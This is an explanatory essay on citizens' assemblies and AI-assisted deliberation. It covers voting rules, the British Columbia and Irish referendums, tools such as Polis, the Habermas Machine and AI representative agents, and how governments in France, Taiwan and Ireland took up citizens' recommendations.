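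An organiser shouldn't force everyone's opinions onto a single scale just to get a tidy result. The third bloc's worry about powerful companies is a separate issue from how strict the rules should be, and it may deserve its own vote.

### Comparing the rules

The 100 members in the first example could use any of four common rules:

| Rule | Result in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, two policies at a time | Depends on the order of votes | The chair can steer it |
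| Supermajority of 70 to change the present rules | Companies stay free | A minority can block change |
| Ranked vote | Pause | One member can reverse it |
| Consensus statement with recorded dissent | No single winner | The authority can pick the parts it likes |

A simple majority is hard to improve on when there are really only two options. It treats both sides equally, and no smaller group can overrule a larger one. With three or more options, the order of votes can change the result unless one option beats each of the others head-to-head. The organiser should therefore publish the order before members state their preferences, or have them vote on every pair.

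Supermajority rules favour whatever happens by default, which makes them difficult to use for decisions about AI. If a 100-member assembly needs 70 votes to stop a model's release, 31 members can let it go ahead, but if it needs 70 votes to permit the release, 31 members can stop it. The choice of default may therefore matter more than the size of the threshold, and organisers should defend it openly.

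A consensus statement suits an assembly that advises rather than decides. Members write down what nearly all of them can accept, and software can now help find wording that opposing groups support. In the example, they might report that 68 prefer licences to no rules and that 65 prefer no rules to a pause. But the statement can end up so vague that it means little, and members may agree to it just to be polite. Dissenters should be able to record their reasons, and a secret ballot on the final text would show how many members really support it.

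### The 60 per cent threshold in British Columbia

In 2004 British Columbia, Canada, asked a citizens' assembly of 160 members to consider how the province elected its parliament. After most of a year's work, the members voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates and each district elects several members. The government put the proposal to a referendum in May 2005.

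By law, the result would bind the government only if at least 60 per cent of valid votes were in favour and the proposal won a majority in at least 48 of the 79 districts. Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005) records a majority in 77 districts but only 57.69 per cent of the total vote. The proposal failed, although about 980,000 people voted for it and 720,000 against. It would have passed if some 39,000 opponents had voted for it instead.

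The governing party had itself won 77 of the 79 seats in 2001 with about 57 per cent of the vote. Many people saw the threshold as a concession to party members who opposed reform. In 2011 the same province abolished a sales tax with less than 55 per cent support in a referendum that needed only a simple majority.

One argument for the higher threshold is that a new voting system affects every later election, and a narrow majority might change it to suit itself. Another is that voters knew little about the proposal. In polls shortly before the referendum, about two-thirds said they knew very little or nothing about it. When the province voted on it again in 2009, support fell to 39.1 per cent, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia. The drop suggests that much of the support in 2005 was not very firm. It doesn't prove that the first majority was mistaken, since the second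 campaign was different, with a map of the new districts and public money for both sides.

In a third vote, in 2018, voters chose between the old system and proportional representation, and on the same ballot ranked three proportional systems. The old system won with 61.3 per cent. Someone who liked only one of the new systems had to answer the first question without knowing which system would win the second. A ballot on whether to regulate AI, and then how, would put voters in the same position.

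### Citizens' Initiative Reviews

British Columbia's assembly members spent months studying a question that most voters barely understood. In a survey after the 2005 vote, more than half of those who voted no said they did so because they didn't feel knowledgeable.

Oregon has tried to share more of what a small group learns with voters. In a Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of 20 to 24 randomly selected citizens studies one ballot measure for three to five days. They question experts and campaigners from both sides, then write a short statement of the main facts and arguments. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, the state prints the statement in the official pamphlet that goes to every registered voter. The panel has no power over the result, which voters still decide.

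People do seem to learn from reading the statement. In *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023) pooled experiments on 13 reviews held between 2010 and 2018, which tested 10,872 registered voters on 82 factual claims. People who read a statement knew more about the policy, and the effect was stronger among those with more faith in deliberation. They found little sign that readers accepted only the facts that suited their side, which is encouraging for a subject as divisive as AI.

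In an experiment, though, researchers show people the statement, while real voters have to open the pamphlet to see it. *The Citizens' Initiative Review*, a presentation in the Oregon legislature's records, reports that most voters became aware of the statements and that a large percentage read them. These findings come from telephone surveys with response rates of 9 per cent in 2010 and 4 per cent in 2012, and people who answer political surveys are probably also more likely to read political pamphlets. Voters who know more also won't necessarily vote better.

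A review would suit a large vote on AI better than a small one. Harwood had 430 voters, so a panel of 24 would have included about one in 18. Ohio's proposed statewide ban on large data centres would go to millions of voters, who can't all attend a meeting. The most likely obstacle is money, because even Oregon has never funded its reviews permanently.

### What makes losers accept a result

Any of these rules will leave some people on the losing side. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for those people's willingness to accept the result. Christopher Anderson and Christine Guillory (1997) compared 11 European democracies and found that supporters of losing parties were less satisfied with democracy than supporters of winning parties. The gap was smaller in countries whose institutions share power more widely.

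Many studies find that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily if they think the procedure was fair and someone listened to them. But Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) found that getting the result they wanted mattered more to people than the fairness of the procedure. A fair procedure can therefore make a defeat easier to accept, but organisers shouldn't expect it to make the losers content.

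Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues tested whether AI could help (*AI and Collective Decisions*, 2026). They recruited 181 Americans online to vote on three proposals about work, such as a $30 minimum wage, and told every participant that the decision had gone against them. Beforehand, about half talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and views. Separately, about half of all participants saw a display that placed other people on a scale from opposition to support, and could hear recordings of those people describing their experiences.

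The display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the group had reached it by 0.77, both large effects. Willingness to abide by the decision, the measure closest to losers' consent, rose by only 0.34, which was not quite statistically significant. Participants' support for the policies themselves hardly changed. The interview made people feel more heard but had no clear effect on their trust. The display also raised trust less among people who had been interviewed, perhaps because they had put more into the process and so took defeat harder.

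The decisions were simulated, so these people lost nothing real. Those who didn't see the display got little more than a result and a brief justification, so a plain page of arguments from both sides might have worked nearly as well as the display. More worryingly, the researchers had picked the profiles in the display so that average support would match the result they wanted to show. This was legitimate in an experiment, but it means the display increased trust in a decision the group had never made. A government or company could use the same technique to make a rigged decision look fair, so outsiders need to be able to check the votes behind any such display.

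Losers also have more reason to accept a result if they might win next time. In British Columbia the losing side was a majority of the voters, and the government offered them a second referendum. But a second vote can't reverse some AI decisions. A town can lift a moratorium on data centres, but once a company has released a model for anyone to download, the people who voted against the release can't undo it.

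## AI tools for larger deliberations

In an hour-long discussion, ten people can each speak for six minutes. A thousand people taking turns would need 100 hours to speak for six minutes each. James Fishkin describes this difficulty as a trilemma, because a process can usually achieve only two of three goals: equal influence, mass participation and real deliberation.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, argue that AI could help with all three, though they admit that much remains untested. AI tools for deliberation do four different jobs. Some map people's opinions, some draft statements that a group might accept, and some speak on a person's behalf. The most extreme imitate people who never took part.

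### Mapping opinions with Polis

Polis is an open-source website where people vote on short statements. The organiser writes the first statements, and participants mark each one agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to one another, but they can add statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on. This works for very large groups. In 2018 more than 33,000 people used it to say what a new German political movement, Aufstehen, should stand for.

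Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most of the table is empty because few people vote on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, as Grossi (2026) explains in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*. It then finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most and uses them to place everyone on a flat map. To form groups, it assigns each person to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats both steps.

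Polis also looks for statements that every group accepts, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls group-informed consensus. If A of the S votes in a group are in favour, Polis estimates the chance that a member agrees as (A + 1) / (S + 2). It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. Suppose 400 people fall into two groups and all of them vote on two statements:

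| | Group of 300 | Group of 100 | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 95% agree | 30% agree | 79% agree | 0.29 |
| Second statement | 75% agree | 75% agree | 75% agree | 0.56 |

The first statement is more popular overall, but the second scores almost twice as high because neither group dislikes it. This scoring is useful to a government that wants a policy opposing camps can accept.

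The groups that Polis reports depend partly on how the software calculates them. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations. The software can report only two to five groups, and in three-quarters of the conversations it reported two. Each calculation starts from the result of the previous one, so the outcome depends partly on the order in which votes arrive. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, he got a different number of groups in 42 of 112 conversations. He doesn't claim that his numbers are more correct, but when an organiser announces that the public "fell into two camps", the split may be due as much to the software's method as to public opinion. Grossi adds that the method can put people in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

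Polis may also exaggerate agreement. From 2018 to March 2025, it chose which statement to show next using a formula that favoured statements people had already agreed with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone had agreed with got 121 times the weight of one that everyone had rejected, other things being equal. A software bug then switched the formula off until July 2026. Gelauff found that 82 per cent of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement, but he couldn't determine how much of this was due to the formula.

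### Agreement on broad statements

The Recursive Public project used Polis in 2023 to ask people about AI, with a grant from OpenAI. The British think tank Chatham House ran it with the AI Objectives Institute and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese volunteer group that had already used Polis to help the government decide how to regulate Uber. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that when participants from around the world could raise any priority they liked, 307 of 389 statements got more than 70 per cent agreement, including 171 that got more than 90 per cent.

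These participants were volunteers, and about half of them worked in or around AI, so they didn't represent the world's public. The statements were also easy to accept. People agreed by 75 to 6, for example, that laws are needed to make the use of AI transparent. That leaves open what companies must disclose, who checks it and what happens if disclosure helps criminals, so OpenAI and its critics could both agree with it.

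The project then asked a group of young people a narrower question, whether an AI's answers on subjects such as women's rights should vary from country to country. Only 2 of 51 statements passed 70 per cent agreement. Devine and colleagues conclude that agreement on AI may break down once people face specific decisions. They are probably right, but the drop from 307 to 2 overstates the breakdown, because it counts only statements that people accepted. The young participants rejected the idea that ChatGPT should answer questions on women's rights differently in different countries fairly clearly, by 207 to 55. When a Taiwanese group discussed the same question, 43 of its 75 statements passed 70 per cent.

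The number of statements people agree on depends heavily on who wrote them and how. An organiser can learn more by following each popular statement with one that includes a trade-off. For example, people who want transparency could vote on whether a company must publish its safety tests even if that delays a useful product by six months.

### Drafting common ground

Polis works only from votes and never analyses what a statement means. Large language models can, and Google DeepMind used two of them to build the Habermas Machine, which it named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works:

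1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, judging by what that person wrote.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots. The voting rule compares drafts head to head, can resolve majority cycles, and stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
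5. The members rank the best drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The program uses these to produce revised drafts, and the members vote again.

All this takes about 15 minutes, and the members never talk to one another.

In 75 groups, Tessler and colleagues had one randomly chosen member write a statement to compete with the machine's, with training and the promise of a bonus. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. That is a modest win over amateurs, and a professional mediator might have done better. Groups also became less divided, on average, after using the machine. The gap between the majority and the minority, which is 60 points when 80 per cent support a proposal and 20 per cent oppose it, widened by about eight points. When people simply read one another's opinions, the gap didn't change.

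Groups also moved closer together when they had preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect may come from having a good mediator, whether human or AI. The AI's clearest advantage is speed, since it can write a statement in seconds while a person needs minutes.

The tool's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of the divided groups on average, and a text analysis found that their views had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Even so, opinions moved towards the majority's side more often than towards the minority's.

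Tessler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people who matched the British population, in three one-hour online sessions. The results were similar. Support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 per cent, for example, while views on Brexit stayed the same. But the same team ran this replication, with no expert witnesses and no decision at stake. Independent replications are hard to find. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a group that shares a mistaken belief may get a well-written statement of it.

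It is also unclear whether the method works for the large groups it is meant for. Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 article that a statement for 1,000 people could be too bland to say much, or could include opinions that nobody expressed, and that no human could easily check it. They suggest splitting the 1,000 into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine these statements in batches of ten, and then combine the results. Participants could at least check their own table's statement. But a view held by one person in ten would average one supporter per table, and might be left out of every table's statement in the first round. An organiser who tries this should collect dissenting views separately.

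Some critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts an argument by Volpe that Habermas never thought discussion should steer towards consensus, and that a machine built to maximise agreement may work against people's freedom to reason for themselves. This is a good reason not to let the machine settle a question, but a weaker reason not to let it write a first draft that people can amend or reject.

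### Sending an AI representative

Either tool still requires people to read, write and return, so their attention limits how much they can take part in, as Low and colleagues (2026) point out in *Habermolt*. One proposed solution is to give each person an AI agent that argues for them.

Google DeepMind tested this in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), asking 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each person tried three methods: joining the discussion themselves, being interviewed by an AI agent that then spoke for them, and being interviewed by a single AI that wrote the budget alone.

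People rated direct discussion 7.6 out of 10, the representatives 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues calculate that the representatives closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 per cent figure matches only one of their three measures of satisfaction, a questionnaire that people filled in after each method. The representatives closed a little over half the gap on the ten-point scale, and about 40 per cent on ratings given during the process.

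A bigger problem is that in the "direct discussion", each person talked with four AI agents. The experiment therefore can't show how AI representatives compare with a conversation among people. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to imagine choosing between those two, the participants split evenly. Most thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one complained that it had been "steamrolled".

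Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions in which AI played both the people and their representatives, to see which agents got their way. They measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted. If someone wanted to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settled on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a match of 80 out of 100.

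Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. They also had more influence when they spoke later, or when they ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than a model from one of four other companies. Simulated people may not behave like real ones, but these results are a serious warning about equality. In a public decision, people who know how to instruct an agent, or can afford a better one, should not get a larger say. If everyone gave their agents these instructions, the advantage would probably disappear, but the agents might find it harder to agree on anything.

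In an earlier version of the experiment, agents that drafted a policy agreed at the first opportunity in every discussion, so the researchers switched to budgets. People who send an agent in their place may also learn nothing from the discussion, because they don't hear the other side.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that AI agents could discuss information that companies won't make public. This might overcome the secrecy that hampers citizens' assemblies on AI, but participants would have no way to check whether their agents had argued well. A safer use is to let an agent follow many minor questions and alert its owner to the few that deserve her time.

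### Simulating the public

Asking a model what people would say, instead of asking the people themselves, would be cheaper still. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* describes a test of this between March and May 2026 against three of Pew's own surveys of American adults. Pew used Claude Opus 4.6 and detailed profile information to create "digital twins" of respondents, gave the twins the same questions, and compared their answers with the respondents' answers.

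The simulated results missed the real ones by 12 points on average. On a question where the public splits 56 to 44, an error of that size can reverse the majority. The errors averaged 15 points for Black adults and 16 for Republicans, and the method was also especially inaccurate for people who rarely or never use the internet. Online consultations tend to miss these people, and simulation is a poor way to supply their views.

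Some of the model's mistakes were stereotypes. In the simulation, 97 per cent of Hispanic adults were likely to follow the football World Cup, when the real figure was 42 per cent. The model also made each party look far more uniform than it is. It had 86 per cent of Democrats thinking it bad for the country that some people are billionaires, compared with 45 per cent of real Democrats. An organiser who relied on such answers could easily miss common ground between the parties.

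Pew tested one model on a low reasoning setting, and a newer one may do better. But to check whether it does on a new question, an organiser would have to survey real people, and that survey would already provide the answer. Simulated respondents are still useful for finding confusing words in a draft questionnaire, but they can't consent to a decision or accept a defeat.

### Trials in Camden and Washington

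The London borough of Camden tried several tools together between September 2025 and March 2026, in a programme called Waves. The programme dealt with care for adults who need support rather than with AI. More than 1,200 residents first said online what mattered most to them. Organisers drew a panel of 50 from those who wanted to continue, and 41 took part. More than 550 residents then commented on the panel's ideas, and 30 panel members returned to write the conclusions. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) gives a delivery budget of £31,500, excluding staff time and evaluation.

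Alternating between a large group and a small one worked fairly well. About 59 per cent of the first participants had never taken part in a council decision, though only 29 per cent were men. The AI was less successful. One platform predicted how residents would vote on ideas they hadn't seen, but the council didn't use the predictions because the supplier had left technical questions unresolved. Another platform, PSi, put people in audio rooms without a facilitator and prompted those who stayed silent. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by Demos, the think tank that led the programme, reports that 83 to 93 per cent of participants felt able to share their ideas, but that some hardly spoke. The council found that PSi still needed staff to run it and to check its AI analysis. The panel had 71 ideas to rank in ten-minute discussions, and many members never discussed some of them. The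 panel used only Zoom for the final sessions.

The panel's conclusions got between 83 and 97 per cent support. Some were specific, such as independent oversight of care funding. Others, such as the expectation that individuals "Act Respectfully & With Kindness", would get support from almost any group.

Washington, D.C., used a different tool, Deliberation.io, to ask residents about AI itself. It launched the site in July 2025 with researchers from MIT and Stanford University. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the open-source software can question people about their reasoning, show them how opinions are distributed and summarise the results as policy. In StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.'s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking*, the city's technology chief said he preferred universities to a commercial supplier because the public could examine their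 methods.

That was a sensible choice, but the question was "How much should DC Government be involved in supporting AI innovation?" Someone who wanted the city to restrict AI had to dispute the premise before answering. Participants were anonymous, and the city didn't check whether they lived in DC because it also wanted to hear from commuters. The results may contain good ideas, but they don't measure what residents think. Four months after the launch, the city was still testing the site and had not set an end date.

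### Questions to ask before using a tool

De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum (2026), in *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy*, held workshops with 35 people from civic organisations about what they found hardest in deliberation. They named including everyone, understanding one another, explaining how a result came about, and working on a larger scale. AI mostly helps with scale, and it can make the other three worse. An organiser should be able to answer these questions before the first participant logs in:

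- Who owns the model, and who chose it? Camden had no say in which tools it tested. If the question is whether to regulate AI companies, none of them should supply the software that summarises the answers, especially since chatbots can persuade the people they interview.

- Can participants check what the software says they think? They should see their own summary or predicted ranking and be able to correct it. The organiser should also publish the anonymous votes, so that others can repeat the analysis.

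- Is a human version available? Hubbard, in *The Ecosystem of Deliberative Technologies for Public Input*, warns that digital tools can leave out people who lack time, money or skills. Camden offered devices and help in libraries, but hardly anyone used the help in the third phase. A phone line or an ordinary meeting may reach more of these people, and their answers should count equally.

- Does everyone get the same tool? If agents speak for people, they should all use the same model, with equal limits on length and a random speaking order.

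- What happens if the software fails? Camden could go back to Zoom because it had staff who knew how to run a discussion without the new tools.

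## Getting governments to act on what citizens recommend

Most mini-publics can only advise, so others have to carry out their conclusions. Uptake is what an authority does with those conclusions, whether it adopts, alters, rejects or ignores them. The Swiss assembly on AI, for example, apparently never got an answer. Uptake depends on the proposals and on politics as well as on how well the citizens did their work.

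### Which proposals governments adopt

The best statistical evidence comes from Spanish towns and cities. Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith describe a sample of 611 proposals from 39 participatory processes in 25 municipalities. In the main analysis, *Cherry-picking participation* (2017), Font, Smith and colleagues used 571 of these to work out why municipalities carried out some proposals and dropped others.

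The features of the proposals mattered most. Municipalities were less likely to carry out a proposal if it was expensive, challenged existing policy or had little support within the municipality. They were also more likely to carry out proposals that came from well-run processes or from participatory budgeting, in which residents choose how to spend part of a public budget. The council sets that money aside before anyone makes a proposal, which may explain part of participatory budgeting's success.

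Many of these processes were open meetings rather than mini-publics, and none was about powerful AI. The pattern probably still applies, because the same pressures act on any government. If an assembly on AI makes recommendations to a council, the council can easily agree to label its chatbot but will find it much harder to cancel the supplier's contract.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported more encouraging results in *Catching the Deliberative Wave* (2020). It collected 289 examples of deliberation by randomly selected citizens. Only 55 of them had data on what happened next. In 76 per cent of those, the authority had carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in 11 per cent it had carried out none. But authorities are more likely to keep records of their successes, and the figures count every recommendation equally, whether it is for a new cycle path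 or a new tax.

Neither study can easily show that citizens changed a decision, since a government may adopt a proposal it was already planning. Julien Vrydagh and Didier Caluwaerts (2020) proposed a way to check and tried it on a citizens' panel about transport in Brussels. They compared policymakers' positions before the panel with its recommendations and with the policy that followed. Organisers can make this comparison possible by asking the authority to publish its plans before the first meeting.

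A government can lose more political support by ignoring a citizens' panel than by never holding one. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) gave 3,102 Belgians different accounts of how a government had reached a decision. Compared with when politicians decided without a panel, political support was higher when the government adopted a panel's recommendations and lower when it rejected them. The decisions were hypothetical, so the effect in real life may be smaller.

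### Ireland's successes and failures

The Irish constitution can change only by referendum, so citizens' recommendations on it have an obvious route to a public vote. In April 2013, 79 per cent of the members of the Constitutional Convention supported same-sex marriage, and 62 per cent of voters approved it in a referendum two years later. On the same day, 73 per cent of voters rejected another of the convention's proposals, to let people stand for president from the age of 21.

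For abortion, the government used an assembly of 99 citizens chaired by a judge. In April 2017, 64 per cent of the members who voted wanted to allow abortion for any reason, most of them with a time limit. This went further than many politicians had expected. A special parliamentary committee then heard its own witnesses and recommended allowing abortion up to 12 weeks. In May 2018, 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban.

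Slugger O'Toole's *Sinn Féin Propose Setting Up A Citizens Assembly on Irish Unity* (2026) quotes an article on the Electoral Reform Society's website that credits the 99 citizens with helping to break years of deadlock. "Helping" is about the right word, because Irish opinion had been moving towards change for years and a referendum might have passed without an assembly. The assembly probably showed nervous politicians that ordinary people could accept a fairly liberal law once they had studied the question. The committee then gave politicians a chance to adopt the proposal as their own.

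Voters rejected both constitutional amendments put to them in March 2024. An assembly on gender equality had recommended replacing the constitution's article on women's duties in the home with one obliging the state to take reasonable measures to support care, both at home and in the wider community. The government's version said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families, and some disability campaigners opposed it as too weak. About 74 per cent of voters rejected it, and 68 per cent rejected a separate amendment that would have extended the constitution's definition of the family to "durable relationships". Nobody can know whether the assembly's wording on care would have passed, but because the government had changed it, the care amendment's defeat is weak evidence that voters disagreed with the assembly.

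Irish governments have also been slow to answer assemblies on less prominent subjects. *Dáil Éireann Debate* (Oireachtas, 2024), a record of the Irish parliament, shows that in May 2024 departments were still drafting responses to the assemblies on local government in Dublin and on biodiversity loss, which had reported in December 2022 and April 2023. In Ó Cathasaigh's *Citizens’ Assembly on Education*, a member of parliament asked how to stop such reports from being "idly left on a shelf". The Taoiseach, Ireland's prime minister, replied that governments had carried out many recommendations but did not have to accept every one.

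### The French president's promise

In 2019, after months of protests that began over a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron promised a citizens' convention on climate change. He said its proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, a vote in parliament or direct regulation. The 150 members met from October 2019 to June 2020 and produced 149 proposals for cutting France's emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. Lawyers helped them turn their ideas into legal text.

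Macron accepted 146 of the proposals and rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. Ministers and parliament then weakened many of the rest. For example, the members had wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. Macron had also promised a referendum on putting climate protection in the constitution. The two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording, so the referendum never took place.

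Estimates of how many proposals France adopted vary widely. In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre calculated that the government had taken up 10 per cent of them unchanged. Slugger O'Toole's *What a genuine citizens' assembly needs* (2026) says that France implemented about 58 per cent in full or in part. The two figures are compatible, since the second was counted later and includes weakened measures. When the members met again in February 2021, they rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10.

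Slugger O'Toole, a Northern Irish politics blog, still describes the convention as the strongest evidence that the method can work nationally. It compares the convention with Climate Assembly UK, which had about a tenth of the budget and was commissioned by parliamentary committees rather than the head of government. Money and a powerful sponsor probably helped. But Macron promised more than he could deliver, because a French president cannot make parliament pass a bill unchanged. A more modest promise would have been easier to keep, and the members would have known from the start that parliament could amend their work.

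### Taiwan's law on fraudulent advertisements

Taiwan acted much faster. By early 2024, criminals were using AI to make advertisements in which celebrities appeared to recommend fake investments. In March the digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers. It selected a group of about 450 volunteers that resembled the population, and they spent a day discussing the problem online in groups of about ten. Participants supported requiring platforms to verify who was paying for an advertisement and to share responsibility for victims' losses if they failed to act.

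Four months later, in July 2024, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with similar rules. Large advertising platforms must verify advertisers, disclose when an advertisement uses a deepfake, and remove fraudulent ones promptly. A platform that breaks the rules can be liable for damages along with the fraudster. President Lai Ching-te's party had no majority in the legislature, so the law needed support from other parties.

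This is probably the clearest example of a national law on AI that followed a mini-public, but it was an easy test. Hardly anyone defends fraud, and most of the cost fell on foreign companies. Taiwan had already passed rules against fake investment advertisements in 2023. The ministry that wanted a stronger law also chose the question and ran the discussion. The citizens may have made the law tougher or easier to pass, but the government was clearly moving toward stricter rules anyway. A proposal to stop a Taiwanese company from making AI chips would have been a far harder test.

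### The proposed Irish assembly on AI

Ireland may be the next country to hold a national assembly on AI, if its government agrees. In December 2025, a parliamentary committee on AI published its first report, with 85 recommendations. One was to hold a citizens' assembly on "Artificial Intelligence Digitalisation and Technology" to bring public dialogue and democratic input into AI policy and ethics, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025).

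The government came closest to answering on 26 February 2026, when the Dáil, the lower house, debated the report. The Oireachtas' *Parliamentary Debates* (2026) show support from both sides of the house. Malcolm Byrne of the governing party Fianna Fáil, who chairs the committee, repeated the recommendation. Darren O'Rourke of Sinn Féin, the main opposition party, said the discussion should reach "every living room in Ireland". Niamh Smyth, the junior minister responsible for AI, said she took on board the idea of an open civic discussion and called it "a really good idea", but she did not say that the government would set up an assembly.

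Official advice then moved in the committee's favour. The National Economic and Social Council (NESC), which advises the Taoiseach, argued in *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026) that experts alone cannot determine the role of AI in society, and called for sustained public debate about which trade-offs people would accept and where to draw red lines. The government welcomed the report in April, according to the Department of the Taoiseach's *NESC Report* (2026). On 9 June the committee repeated its call in a second report. The committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan of Fine Gael, the other large governing party, said in the party's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government "must" establish the assembly.

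A week later the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, answered 20 parliamentary questions on AI strategy together. Neither he nor any of the members who spoke, including Byrne, mentioned an assembly, according to the Oireachtas' *Parliamentary Debates* (2026) for 16 June. Most of the members asked about children and social media. Martin proposed a forum in which the government, unions and employers would discuss AI at work. He was still describing that plan at an AI summit in Dublin in October, as reported in LBC's *Government does not ‘envisage’ public sector job displacement because of AI* (2026).

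By early December 2026 the government had apparently neither accepted nor rejected the assembly. The forum would be useful, but as a meeting of stakeholders it could not replace a citizens' assembly.

The committee can't create the assembly itself. In a written answer in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate* (2025), Martin said that both houses of parliament set up assemblies by passing resolutions, and the government normally controls enough votes to decide whether these pass. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since his department spent about €1.6 million on the most recent assembly, on drugs use, which is close to the €1.5 million start-up budget for Ireland's new AI office.

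Timing is a bigger problem. The Irish government published a national AI strategy in February 2026, with 90 planned actions up to 2030, so it has no obvious upcoming decision for citizens to advise on. The proposed subject is also far too broad, and European Union law already settles many of the rules for AI companies. An assembly would have more influence on something Irish ministers still control, such as the use of AI in public services or the electricity supply to data centres. It could also advise on the position Ireland should take when the EU next changes its AI law.

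### Steps that make uptake more likely

An organiser can make it harder for a government to ignore what citizens recommend, even though the government may still disagree. The steps for doing this are mostly lessons from the cases, since nobody has tested them in controlled experiments.

- Get a written mandate before sending any invitations. It should name the authority that will respond, the decision that is open and the limits on it. The authority should promise only what it has the power to do. In Ireland, the resolution that sets up an assembly could contain all of this.

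- Set a deadline for a reasoned reply. The authority should accept, alter or reject each proposal, explain why, and name the person who will carry out the ones it accepts. Ireland promised to answer each report of its Constitutional Convention within four months, but it often missed the date and suffered no penalty. A missed deadline should therefore trigger something, such as a parliamentary hearing at which the minister has to explain the delay. For AI, the reply also has to come before the contract is signed or the bill passes.

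- Find sponsors in several parties, in case the minister loses office. The Irish AI proposal is in a good position here, with public support from members of three large parties. Sponsors inside the civil service matter too, since Font and colleagues found that proposals without support within the municipality did badly.

- Pay for a follow-up session in advance. Members can meet again after six months or a year, question the minister and publish their assessment. The French members' score of 3.3 didn't restore their proposals, but it gave journalists and opposition parties a simple measure of the government's response.

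- Plan a route to a vote, in parliament or at the polls. If ministers change the citizens' wording, they should publish both versions and ask the members whether the new one still says what they meant. Referendums have critics of their own. An opinion article, The Irish Times' *Referendums aren’t always a good idea* (2026), argues that a government which calls an optional one is avoiding the judgment that voters hired it to exercise. A recorded vote in parliament avoids that problem and still forces politicians to take a position.

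Members can ask officials what each proposal would cost and which existing policy it would replace, then fix any practical faults before a minister uses them as an excuse not to act. But if members take this too far and recommend only cheap and familiar things, the government will readily adopt their proposals and the assembly will have almost no influence. Organisers should therefore judge success by what happened to the few proposals that members cared about most.

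### Should a small panel's advice carry this much weight?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks governments have good democratic reasons not to follow a mini-public automatically. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that people govern themselves only if they can come to see the laws they obey as reasonable. When a law rests on a panel's authority, they have to defer blindly to panel members they didn't choose and can't remove.

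Her argument depends on deliberation changing the members' views. They may resemble the public when they arrive, but after several days of studying the subject, some have changed their minds and the group no longer thinks as the public does, which is the purpose of the exercise. Suppose 70 per cent of an assembly wants the state to license powerful AI models, while 60 per cent of the public opposes it. If the government follows the assembly, it imposes the policy on a majority that has neither heard the evidence nor been persuaded.

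Supporters of mini-publics often reply that the public would have agreed if it had studied the question too. Lafont answers that no individual can know that she would have agreed. Thirty per cent of the assembly heard the same evidence and still opposed licensing, so a citizen at home can't tell which side she would have joined.

Mark Warren and John Gastil (2015) offer a more practical defence. Nobody has time to study every public question, so people already rely on juries, scientists and politicians. They can rely on a citizens' panel too, without trusting it blindly, if they can check how organisers chose it, what evidence it heard and whether its members had anything to gain. This is a good reason to use a panel's findings when deciding how to vote, but a less convincing reason to let the panel decide, because most people won't check.

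Hélène Landemore goes further in *Open Democracy* (2020), arguing that a lottery is itself a democratic way to choose representatives because it gives everyone an equal chance of holding power, while elections favour the rich and well connected. Elected politicians also pass laws that most people oppose. But voters can remove those politicians at the next election, and they have no such power over assembly members, who leave when the assembly ends. Landemore's reply is stronger where elections work badly, for example where one party draws the districts to keep itself in power.

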